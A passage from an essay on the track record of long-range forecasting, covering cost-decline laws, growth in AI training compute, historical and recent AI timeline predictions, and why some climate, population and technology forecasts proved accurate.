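which he rounded up. In 2020 a $700 graphics card performed about 30 trillion operations a second, several hundred times fewer. Counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use narrows the gap to roughly a hundredfold. From the same starting point, doubling every 18 months gives 83 trillion and doubling every two years gives 6 trillion. The outcome lies between them, so most of Kurzweil's error came from the doubling time.

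### Are such trends predictable in general?

Moore's law is famous because it worked, so it says little about how well technology trends usually hold. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer memory. They took each past year in turn, fitted the rules to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with what followed. The two best-known rules are

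Moore's law: cost = A × e^(−rt)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total number of units ever produced, and A, B, r and w are constants fitted to each technology. Under Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles.

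Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The two laws performed similarly because production itself usually grows exponentially. If solar panels get about 10 per cent cheaper every year and total production doubles every three years, costs fall 26 per cent with each doubling, and nobody can tell from the data whether time or experience caused the fall. The cause matters to governments because subsidising production speeds up progress under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

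Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. Each year it changes by the average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In its simplest form, the typical error is

error = K × √(τ + τ²/n)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and n is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend itself, and it dominates once the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back.

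"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tested a formula for how forecast errors grow with time, using more than 6,000 retrospective forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew much as the formula predicted, but they were larger, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another. After allowing for this, the formula predicted the spread of errors well.

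For solar panels, K is 0.15 and the trend is a fall of about 10 per cent a year, from $0.82 per watt in 2013. Seventeen years of that trend give a central forecast for 2030 of

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt

With 33 yearly changes in the data, the simple formula gives an error of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76, and allowing for runs of bad years raises it to 1.03. Going two errors above and below the forecast gives a 95 per cent range from about 2 cents to $1.18. There is still a 5 per cent chance, according to the forecast, that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

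Prices have so far fallen faster than the central forecast. For 2025, the same calculation gives 25 cents, with a range from 5 cents to $1.27. Chinese panels sold that year for about 10 cents, or 7 cents in 2013 money. The central forecast was more than three times the actual price, but the actual price was within the range.

Moore's 1965 forecast was off by a factor of two, which looks ordinary by this standard. If component counts vary about as much as transistor costs, for which K is 0.24, a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes would typically be off by a factor of nearly four.

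Farmer and Lafond's study probably makes technology look more predictable than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. One of those was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. In the longest-range forecasts, progress also tended to be slower than predicted.

Extending the trend of an existing technology is also easier than predicting which new technology will be important. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's *Technology Review* did poorly at picking breakthrough technologies.

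### Computing power for training AI

The trend that now matters most to AI forecasters is growth in the computation used to train a model, that is, to fit it to data. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Across more kinds of model, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010.

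Estimates of this rate have changed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative notes that OpenAI estimated a doubling every 3.4 months in 2018, while researchers who looked at more models in 2022 found a doubling about every six months. Over six years, doubling every 3.4 months produces about 160 times as much growth as doubling every 5.2 months. The current rate is also uncertain because companies now disclose less. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was still xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

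Most of this growth comes from spending. The cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed growth, so better chips account for only about a quarter of the doublings.

Moore's 1975 method of asking how long each cause of growth can continue also works for AI training runs. One cause is that companies train each model for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year and will reach about nine months around 2027, and longer runs are probably not worthwhile. Companies could make up for this by using more chips, but the chip supply is growing more slowly than the training runs. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. Training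 runs can keep growing twice as fast as the chip supply only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry's investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Five doublings would take it to $32 trillion, about a quarter of the world's present output. In 1995 Moore used the same kind of calculation to show that the chip industry's growth had to slow, because on trend the industry would make up the entire world economy by the middle of this century.

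Finance may become a limit sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported in *AI data centers* that investment by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. But on its trends page, it expects the growth in training computation, and the main causes of that growth, to continue through 2030.

If training computation kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase about 3,100-fold in five years. If training times stopped lengthening and no other source of growth made up for it, the increase would be about 600-fold. If spending on each training run also stopped growing, only improvements in chips would remain, and the increase would be about 7-fold.

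## Forecasts of machine intelligence from 1950 to 2026

Moravec and Kurzweil could forecast computing power by extrapolating from past measurements. Nobody had a similar measurement of intelligence, so people who forecast thinking machines usually named a task and guessed when a machine would be able to do it. The best-known early forecasts were decades too early. But in 2025 and 2026, AI reached many milestones sooner than most forecasters expected.

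### Turing's test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. He predicted that in about fifty years a machine with a storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

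Turing also worked out how long it would take to fill that storage by hand. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would produce

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

Turing was right about the storage, since an ordinary personal computer had roughly that much working memory in 2000. But no program of the time could play the imitation game. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, offered a grand prize for passing such a test robustly. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), nobody won the grand prize, and the contest ended in 2020.

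For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 people, some psychology students and the rest found online, to play the game. Each questioner had five minutes to talk to a person and a machine at the same time. The table gives the share of games in which questioners identified the machine correctly. The "persona" was an instruction to act like an introverted young person who uses slang.

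| Machine | All games | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% | 31% | 24% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 44% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 64% | 72% | 58% |
| ELIZA | 77% | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 79% | 83% | 75% |

Turing's forecast requires that questioners identify the machine correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. With the persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 easily met this threshold, and questioners took it for the human much more often than they chose the real person. Without the persona, it passed overall but narrowly failed among the students. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of passing among the online participants, so Turing's threshold is not very demanding when the questioners are careless.

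Machines passed an easier version of the game, with one partner at a time, slightly earlier. In a large public experiment in 2023, people talking to a bot recognised it only 60 per cent of the time. Turing's forecast therefore came true between 2023 and 2025, about 25 years late. That is fairly accurate for a forecast made when only a handful of computers existed, but the successful machines needed far more storage than he expected. LLaMa-3.1 contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6,500 times the capacity he specified.

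In a 1952 BBC discussion, Turing said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine had a chance of passing a stricter test, with no questions barred.

### Chess and theorems

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made a much larger error. In a talk in November 1957, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, almost 40 years after the talk.

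Simon and Newell had reason to be optimistic about computer chess. In 1956 their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. But they could predict little from this about how fast chess programs would improve. By 1990 Kurzweil had decades of chess results to extrapolate, and he predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by about 2000. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

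It is harder to say when a computer first proved an important new theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though few people outside the field would call it important. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Simon and Newell's predicted date was therefore either 29 or 59 years too early, depending on what counts as important.

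In 1965 Simon went further and predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In late 2026 machines can do much of the work of mathematicians and programmers, but not that of plumbers or nurses.

Later accounts exaggerate some of the early optimism. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, are a common example. In a talk on past predictions, Stuart Armstrong said they were basically predicting that a few months' work would produce something at or close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. In their proposal, they promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of a list of problems.

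### Estimates based on the brain

Moravec wrote in 1988 that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he later made a public bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. The bet requires two-hour interviews instead of five-minute ones, so the 2025 results do not settle it.

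Neither date has arrived, but Moravec's and Kurzweil's reasoning already looks incomplete. Both assumed that suitable software would follow soon after computers matched the brain's processing power. The largest supercomputers had passed Moravec's figure for the brain by 2002 and reached Kurzweil's in 2012, but they were nowhere near as intelligent as people. Both estimates also left out the computation that modern AI systems need for training. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1, which would take a computer running at Moravec's 10 trillion operations a second about 120,000 years.

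In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published an estimate that did include training. She estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Since nobody knew how much computation that would take, she used comparisons with biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation of all the animal brains in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. Several estimates for artificial neural networks about as powerful as the brain fell between these two.

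Cotra then projected three trends. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, better chips make it cheaper, and companies spend more. A simplified version with round numbers shows how these produce a date. Suppose training would need 10³⁴ operations with the algorithms of 2020, and the largest run that anybody could afford that year was 10²⁴. The gap is a factor of 10¹⁰, or about 33 doublings. If algorithms and chips each improve twofold every two and a half years and spending doubles every two years, which is close to what Cotra assumed, the gap closes by

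0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year

and disappears after about 26 years, in 2046.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that Cotra's full model gave roughly an 8 per cent chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 46 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. Cotra herself forecast an even chance of transformative AI by 2050. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) put the chance of advanced AI by 2050 at about 20 per cent.

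Some critics rejected the whole approach. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the computation used by brains or evolution is almost no guide to what a machine will need, since machines work differently, and he cited Moravec's estimate as an earlier failure of the same kind. Later critics have focused on one input, the rate at which algorithms improve. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that improvements in language-model algorithms had been halving the computation needed about every eight months. Using that rate in the simplified version closes the gap by 2.4 doublings a year instead of 1.3 and moves the date from 2046 to 2034.

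In 2022, Cotra moved her even-chance date to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI could transform the world by automating research, well before it could do everything else. In December 2024 she registered predictions for the end of 2025. She later reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that they had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

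### Ninety-five public predictions

Famous predictions may be unusually bad. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a broader sample of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common predicted dates were 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when people made the predictions.

All forecasts of machine intelligence made before 2000 have failed. A date about twenty years away is close enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

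Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, a result that was often cited but mistaken. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, traced the mistake to how the pair had built and read a spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, says that both men agreed with her. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, explains that the two of them misunderstood the codes he had used for the data. Correcting the error removes this study's evidence that experts do no better than non-experts, but it does not show that they do better.

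A second problem is that the dataset collects public statements, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to announce a date than people who don't. Such a collection will make a field look more optimistic than it is. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American researchers working in or near the field, and most of them thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala counted the whole survey as one prediction, although it covered about ten times as many people as the other predictions known from before 1980.

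### Surveys of researchers

Modern surveys reduce this problem by inviting everybody in a defined group. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in which the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050 (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). AI Impacts began a series of surveys in 2016, inviting researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round.

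Survey respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines will be able to fully automate every occupation. For each milestone, a respondent pairs three years with three probabilities. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. The table gives the year when the combined curve for each milestone reaches 50 per cent.

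| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in a single year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. Few respondents can have revised their forecasts between surveys, because each survey had mostly different respondents. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016, and that 17 per cent of the researchers invited in 2022 replied.

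The wording of the question affected forecasts much more than the year of the survey. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. The researchers surveyed evidently had no settled view. Adamczewski argues in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) against quoting a single median year, and instead gives a range, with a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

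*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that replies may also be skewed towards people who are hopeful about their field. If so, the bias did not make researchers too optimistic about the milestones AI has since reached. In 2016 they expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and language models could do so by 2023. The error was far larger in mathematics. In December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published its Millennium Prize solution less than two years after that forecast.

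### Todd's review of 18 months

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, published a review in October 2026 of forecasts from the previous 18 months. Many came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for precise predictions. Todd is a member of the panel and included his own forecasts.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
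|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
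| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were too low, even though he had been more optimistic than most. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, by a small margin.

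The largest surprise was again in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median forecast among 339 experts was a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early scores. He argues that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. A forecaster who sees the first as a gain of only two points will expect far too little progress.

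*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, appears to have predicted faster progress than occurred. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman in about two and a half years. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

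Forecasters also did well on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none.

Todd's review is good evidence that most people underestimated progress in this period, but the forecasts in it are not independent. When models improve faster than expected, scores in mathematics and programming rise together, and revenue tends to follow. Five forecasts that are all too low for the same reason therefore provide little more evidence than one. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, though his selection did not make him look good.

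### From too early to too late

Forecasts shifted from overprediction to underprediction partly because the people whose forecasts are scored changed. Turing, Simon and Newell volunteered their predictions, while many recent ones come from surveys and panels. In both periods, people who volunteered forecasts tended to expect AI sooner than those who were surveyed. Michie's respondents in 1972 were much more cautious than Simon, and *AI 2027* gave much earlier dates than the median researcher.

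This explains only part of the change. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected progress in mathematics to come decades later than it did, the opposite of Simon and Newell's error. Forecasters also seem to have become more cautious after past failures, perhaps too cautious. Someone who remembered fifty years of missed dates could reasonably doubt that the rapid progress of 2024 would last.

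Accuracy over 18 months is weak evidence of who will be right over several decades. Anyone comparing forecasters in 1990 would have rated the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus well above Simon. In 1965 Dreyfus argued, in Armstrong's summary, that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential. He looked right for a long time, but AI has clearly passed that limit since. The optimists of 2025 have been tested only in a period of fast progress, which favours them. Landsberg's 1963 energy forecast similarly looked excellent in 1980 but poor by 2000.

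Forecasters looking 18 months ahead mainly have to judge how fast existing methods will improve, but those looking decades ahead have to judge whether the causes of that improvement will last. One of those causes, the fast growth in spending on computing power, cannot continue indefinitely.

The measures also become less useful over time. FrontierMath scores have reached 94 per cent, which leaves almost no room to show further progress. The length of task that AI can complete has no upper limit, but extending its trend soon gives absurd results. Starting from three hours in April 2026, doubling every seven months would lead in ten years to tasks that take a person more than 200 years of full-time work. Doubling every four months would lead to tasks over 7,000 times longer than that, although after 18 months the two projections would differ only by a factor of about four.

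Long-range forecasts therefore have to use broader milestones such as AGI, which are harder to score. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report does not define AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether the forecast came true.

LEAP does define AGI, as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that in spring 2026, a few months before OpenAI published the Millennium Prize solution, the panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050. Even this forecast depends partly on opinion, because the panel's members were predicting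 when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists.

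## What separated accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2050, but enough older forecasts have come due to compare the accurate ones with the inaccurate ones. The table gives each forecast's unconditional error and its conditional error, which is the error after replacing the assumed inputs with the real ones. A dash means that the forecast had no separate inputs or that nobody has calculated the conditional error.

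| Forecast | Years ahead | Quantity | Unconditional error | Conditional error | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | No date | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | – | +80% | Poor data on infrared absorption |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 30 | Global warming | About 9% | About +60% | No ocean delay and only one gas, which offset each other |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 29 | Global warming | +54% | +21% | Greenhouse gases grew more slowly than assumed |
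| IPCC, 1996 | 30 | Sea-level rise | −11% | – | Too little melting ice |
| Mainz model, 1985 | 0 | Antarctic ozone loss | About −90% | About −90% | Missing chemistry in cold air |
| UN, 1958 | 42 | World population | +2% | Near 0 | Birth and death rates both too high |
| Pearl and Reed, 1920 | 80 | US population | −34% | – | Fixed maximum |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | 28 | US energy use | +95% | – | Constant growth rate |
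| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 21 | US energy use | +63% | Nearly the same | Too little technical progress |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1962 | 38 | Nuclear share of US electricity | +150% | – | Reactors did not get cheaper |
| Hubbert, 1956 | 14 | Year of US oil peak | 0 to 5 years early | About 15 years late | Too little recoverable oil |
| Moore, 1965 | 10 | Components per chip | +100% | – | Gains from cleverer design ran out |
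| Kurzweil, 1999 | 21 | Speed of a personal computer | Several hundred times too high | – | Doubling time too short |
| Turing, 1950 | 50 | Year a machine passes his test | About 25 years early | – | Programs needed far more storage |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | 10 | Year a computer is chess champion | 30 years early | – | One early program was a poor guide |
| AI researchers, 2024 | 30 | Year AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 28 years late | – | Progress sped up |

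How far ahead a forecast looked did not determine whether it was accurate. The UN forecast world population 42 years ahead to within 2 per cent, while the ozone model predicted only a tenth of the ozone loss that was already happening.

The UN's conditional error is close to zero because population is just the starting number plus births, minus deaths, plus net migration, so any demographer with the right rates will get the right total. The conditional score is a real test for the climate models, because a model given the correct greenhouse gas levels can still predict the wrong temperature.

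### Six explanations

Six explanations for why a forecast was accurate are worth testing against these cases: it relied on a stable physical law, the thing it forecast turned over slowly, it forecast a total in which errors cancelled, the outcome depended little on human choice, it included all the relevant mechanisms, and its model was simple.

A stable physical law mainly improves the conditional score. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat the same way it did in 1970, and most of the climate projections matched the observations after the correction for forcing. But Hansen's group could not use that physics to predict how much halocarbon factories would release. Stable laws also didn't help the ozone modellers, who had left out important reactions. Moore's forecast was not based on a physical law, yet his projection of one doubling every two years was still within a factor of three of the actual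 figure after four decades.

Slow turnover helps keep a forecast accurate for roughly as long as the existing people or equipment last. Pearl and Reed's curve for the US population was within 2 per cent after thirty years and a third too low after eighty, when almost everyone alive in 1920 had died. But a total that changes slowly can still depend on decisions made year to year. Power stations run for decades, so a country's mix of them shifts gradually, but utilities can stop ordering reactors within a year or two. The Atomic Energy Commission's forecast of nuclear capacity was therefore in effect a forecast of orders.

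Totals are easier to forecast than their parts only if the errors in the parts are fairly independent. If a total has n equal parts, each with a typical error of e, and the correlation between any two errors is r, then

error of the total = e × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

National population forecasts are off by about 17 per cent after thirty years. If 100 countries of equal size had independent errors, most of the errors would cancel and their total would be off by only 1.7 per cent. With a correlation of just 0.25 between the errors, it would be off by 8.6 per cent. Oil prices rose for everyone in 1973, so forecasts of energy use by cars, homes and factories were all likely to be too high, and adding them up could not cancel much of the error.

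Forecasts that depend on human choices can still be accurate. World population was among the best forecasts in the table, even though births depend on the choices of billions of people. Choices are harder to forecast when a few people can decide for everyone, as the oil producers did in 1973 and the governments that signed the Montreal Protocol did in 1987. The baby boom is an exception to this pattern, because millions of American couples changed their behaviour at about the same time without a central decision.

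The worst conditional errors came from models that left out mechanisms. The ozone models omitted reactions on cloud particles, and the energy models of around 1980 included no way for the economy to speed up technical progress. But a forecast can leave out a great deal and still be accurate, as Mitchell's was.

Simple models did about as well as complicated ones. Hansen's group was more accurate with its simple 1981 model than with its three-dimensional 1988 model, and the UN's 1958 forecast was better than its more detailed 1968 one. But Dupree and West assumed a constant growth rate, which is about as simple as a model can be, and their forecast was 95 per cent too high. Extra detail helped when it described something the forecaster knew. Over thirty years, demographers who counted people by age had errors about 30 per cent smaller than if they had assumed a constant growth rate.

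A mechanism missing from the forecast is therefore the best single predictor of a large error, and slow turnover in the thing being forecast is the best protection against one over a few decades. Moore's law is an exception, because it was accurate even though chips change quickly, a few companies decide how fast, and no errors cancel. Hubbert's date for the oil peak is another, since it was accurate only because his estimate of the amount of oil was wrong.

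### Models that can earn confidence

Two researchers, Hodges and Dewar, proposed a stricter test, which Craig and colleagues apply to energy. They argue that a model can give predictions worth high confidence only if the situation it describes meets four conditions:

1. People can observe it.
2. Its structure stays the same over time.
3. Its structure stays the same when conditions outside the model vary.
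4. People can collect plenty of accurate data about it.

Satellite orbits meet all four conditions, which is why satellite navigation works. Craig and colleagues conclude that long-range energy demand does not meet conditions 2 and 3, because people keep inventing machines and reorganising institutions.

The warming caused by a given forcing comes close to meeting all four conditions, although there is only one Earth to measure and its ice sheets may behave differently as the sea warms. The ozone models failed condition 3 because the chemistry changed in the cold polar air. Population meets condition 2 only in part, since people age at a fixed rate but the number of children they want changes. Some countries' population counts are also too poor to meet condition 4. Oil production and computing eventually fail condition 2, as computing did when clock speeds stopped rising. Machine intelligence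 arguably fails condition 1 as well, because researchers do not agree on how to measure it.

A model that fails the test can still be useful. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) identifies six legitimate uses for models that nobody has adequately validated, such as models of combat. Craig and colleagues draw on this work in their own list of uses for energy models, which includes exposing gaps in the data and training managers, but not accurate prediction.

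The test is better at identifying which forecasts deserve confidence than which will turn out right. World population and Moore's law both fail at least one of its conditions, yet forecasters did well with both for forty years.

### Evidence from hundreds of forecasts

Sixteen hand-picked cases can suggest explanations but not test them properly. Several researchers have scored much larger sets of forecasts, mostly predictions that something will exist or happen by a certain date.

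In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45 per cent earned an average rating of "okay" or better. The experts gave some of their highest marks to business computers and direct satellite broadcasting, and some of their lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Forecasters of computing could extend the steady doubling that chip makers had already seen for several years by 1967, but forecasters of hibernation had no such trend.

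Earlier predictions had a similar success rate. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in that period had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical experts did little or no better than anyone else, and people predicted new technologies more accurately than the effects of those technologies.

Fye and colleagues (2013) analysed 300 technology forecasts and found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Muehlhauser then commissioned the firm behind that analysis to study longer forecasts on more subjects. This led to the largest study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Mullins collected 769 forecasts, all looking at least ten years ahead, from 16 reports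 published between 1964 and 2000, and was able to check 435 of them. She counted a forecast as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast period, or three years for a ten-year forecast. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35 per cent) succeeded.

The next table leaves out two methods with eight forecasts or fewer. It also leaves out 12 failed forecasts with extreme errors, which Mullins excluded from her tests.

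| Method | Reports | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 3 | 78 | 49% |
| Qualitative trends | 1 | 36 | 42% |
| Models | 5 | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 4 | 128 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 1 | 58 | 17% |
| Random guess | – | – | 21% |

Four of the five methods in Mullins's table beat a guess by more than chance would easily explain, while expert opinion scored below the guess. Mullins concludes that every method is more accurate than guessing, but this does not follow from her test, which found only that no method was significantly worse than a guess.

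The advantage of trends over experts is also less certain than it looks, because nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report and all of the forecasts from qualitative trends came from a single NASA report. The three reports that used quantitative trends had success rates of 20, 43 and 68 per cent. The choice of report therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

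Mullins found that forecasts over more than twenty years succeeded about as often as ten-year forecasts (37 per cent against 34), but her rule gave the longer forecasts more room for error. A ten-year forecast had a window of about 7 years, and a 25-year forecast had one of about 16. For her random-guess baseline, she assumed that an event could fall anywhere in a span of 59 years, so a guess would succeed 12 per cent of the time at ten years and 27 per cent at 25 years. The ten-year forecasts therefore beat guessing by a clearly wider margin than the longer ones did. Muehlhauser did not find this baseline convincing, so the comparison is only rough.

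Mullins also reports that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This finding covers only the 236 forecasts whose events had a known date, so it leaves out forecasts of events that never happened, such as the most over-optimistic ones.

Economic forecasts were the least accurate, with 17 successes out of 91 (19 per cent), compared with 41 per cent for demographic forecasts and 37 per cent for technology forecasts. The low score for the economy fits the idea that slow-changing things are easier to forecast, but the gap between demographic and technology forecasts is small enough to be due to chance. Mullins found no combination of characteristics that predicted accuracy, but she required any such formula to explain four fifths of the variation, which is a very demanding threshold for data of this kind.

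Forecasts of military technology appear to have done much better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored forecasts that several authors made in the 1990s about 2020. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti put the accuracy at 76 per cent or better, depending on the definition. Both men had held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, and they present the result as support for using long-range forecasts to plan military research, so they had some interest in a high score. They also warn that assessments by different groups are hard to compare if their methods differ, so the gap between 76 and 35 per cent may be due as much to the scoring as to the forecasters.

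The political scientist Philip Tetlock avoided much of this trouble by fixing the possible answers in advance. For example, he asked whether a country's borders would stay the same, expand or contract, so a random answer had a one in three chance of being right. His specialists did well on the 25-year questions about nuclear weapons, which suggests that expertise helps more than Wise's results imply when the questions are precise. Muehlhauser found a smaller decline in expert accuracy over time than he had assumed, although people often cite Tetlock's earlier work to argue that accuracy falls towards chance within five years.

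### How strictly to score a futurist

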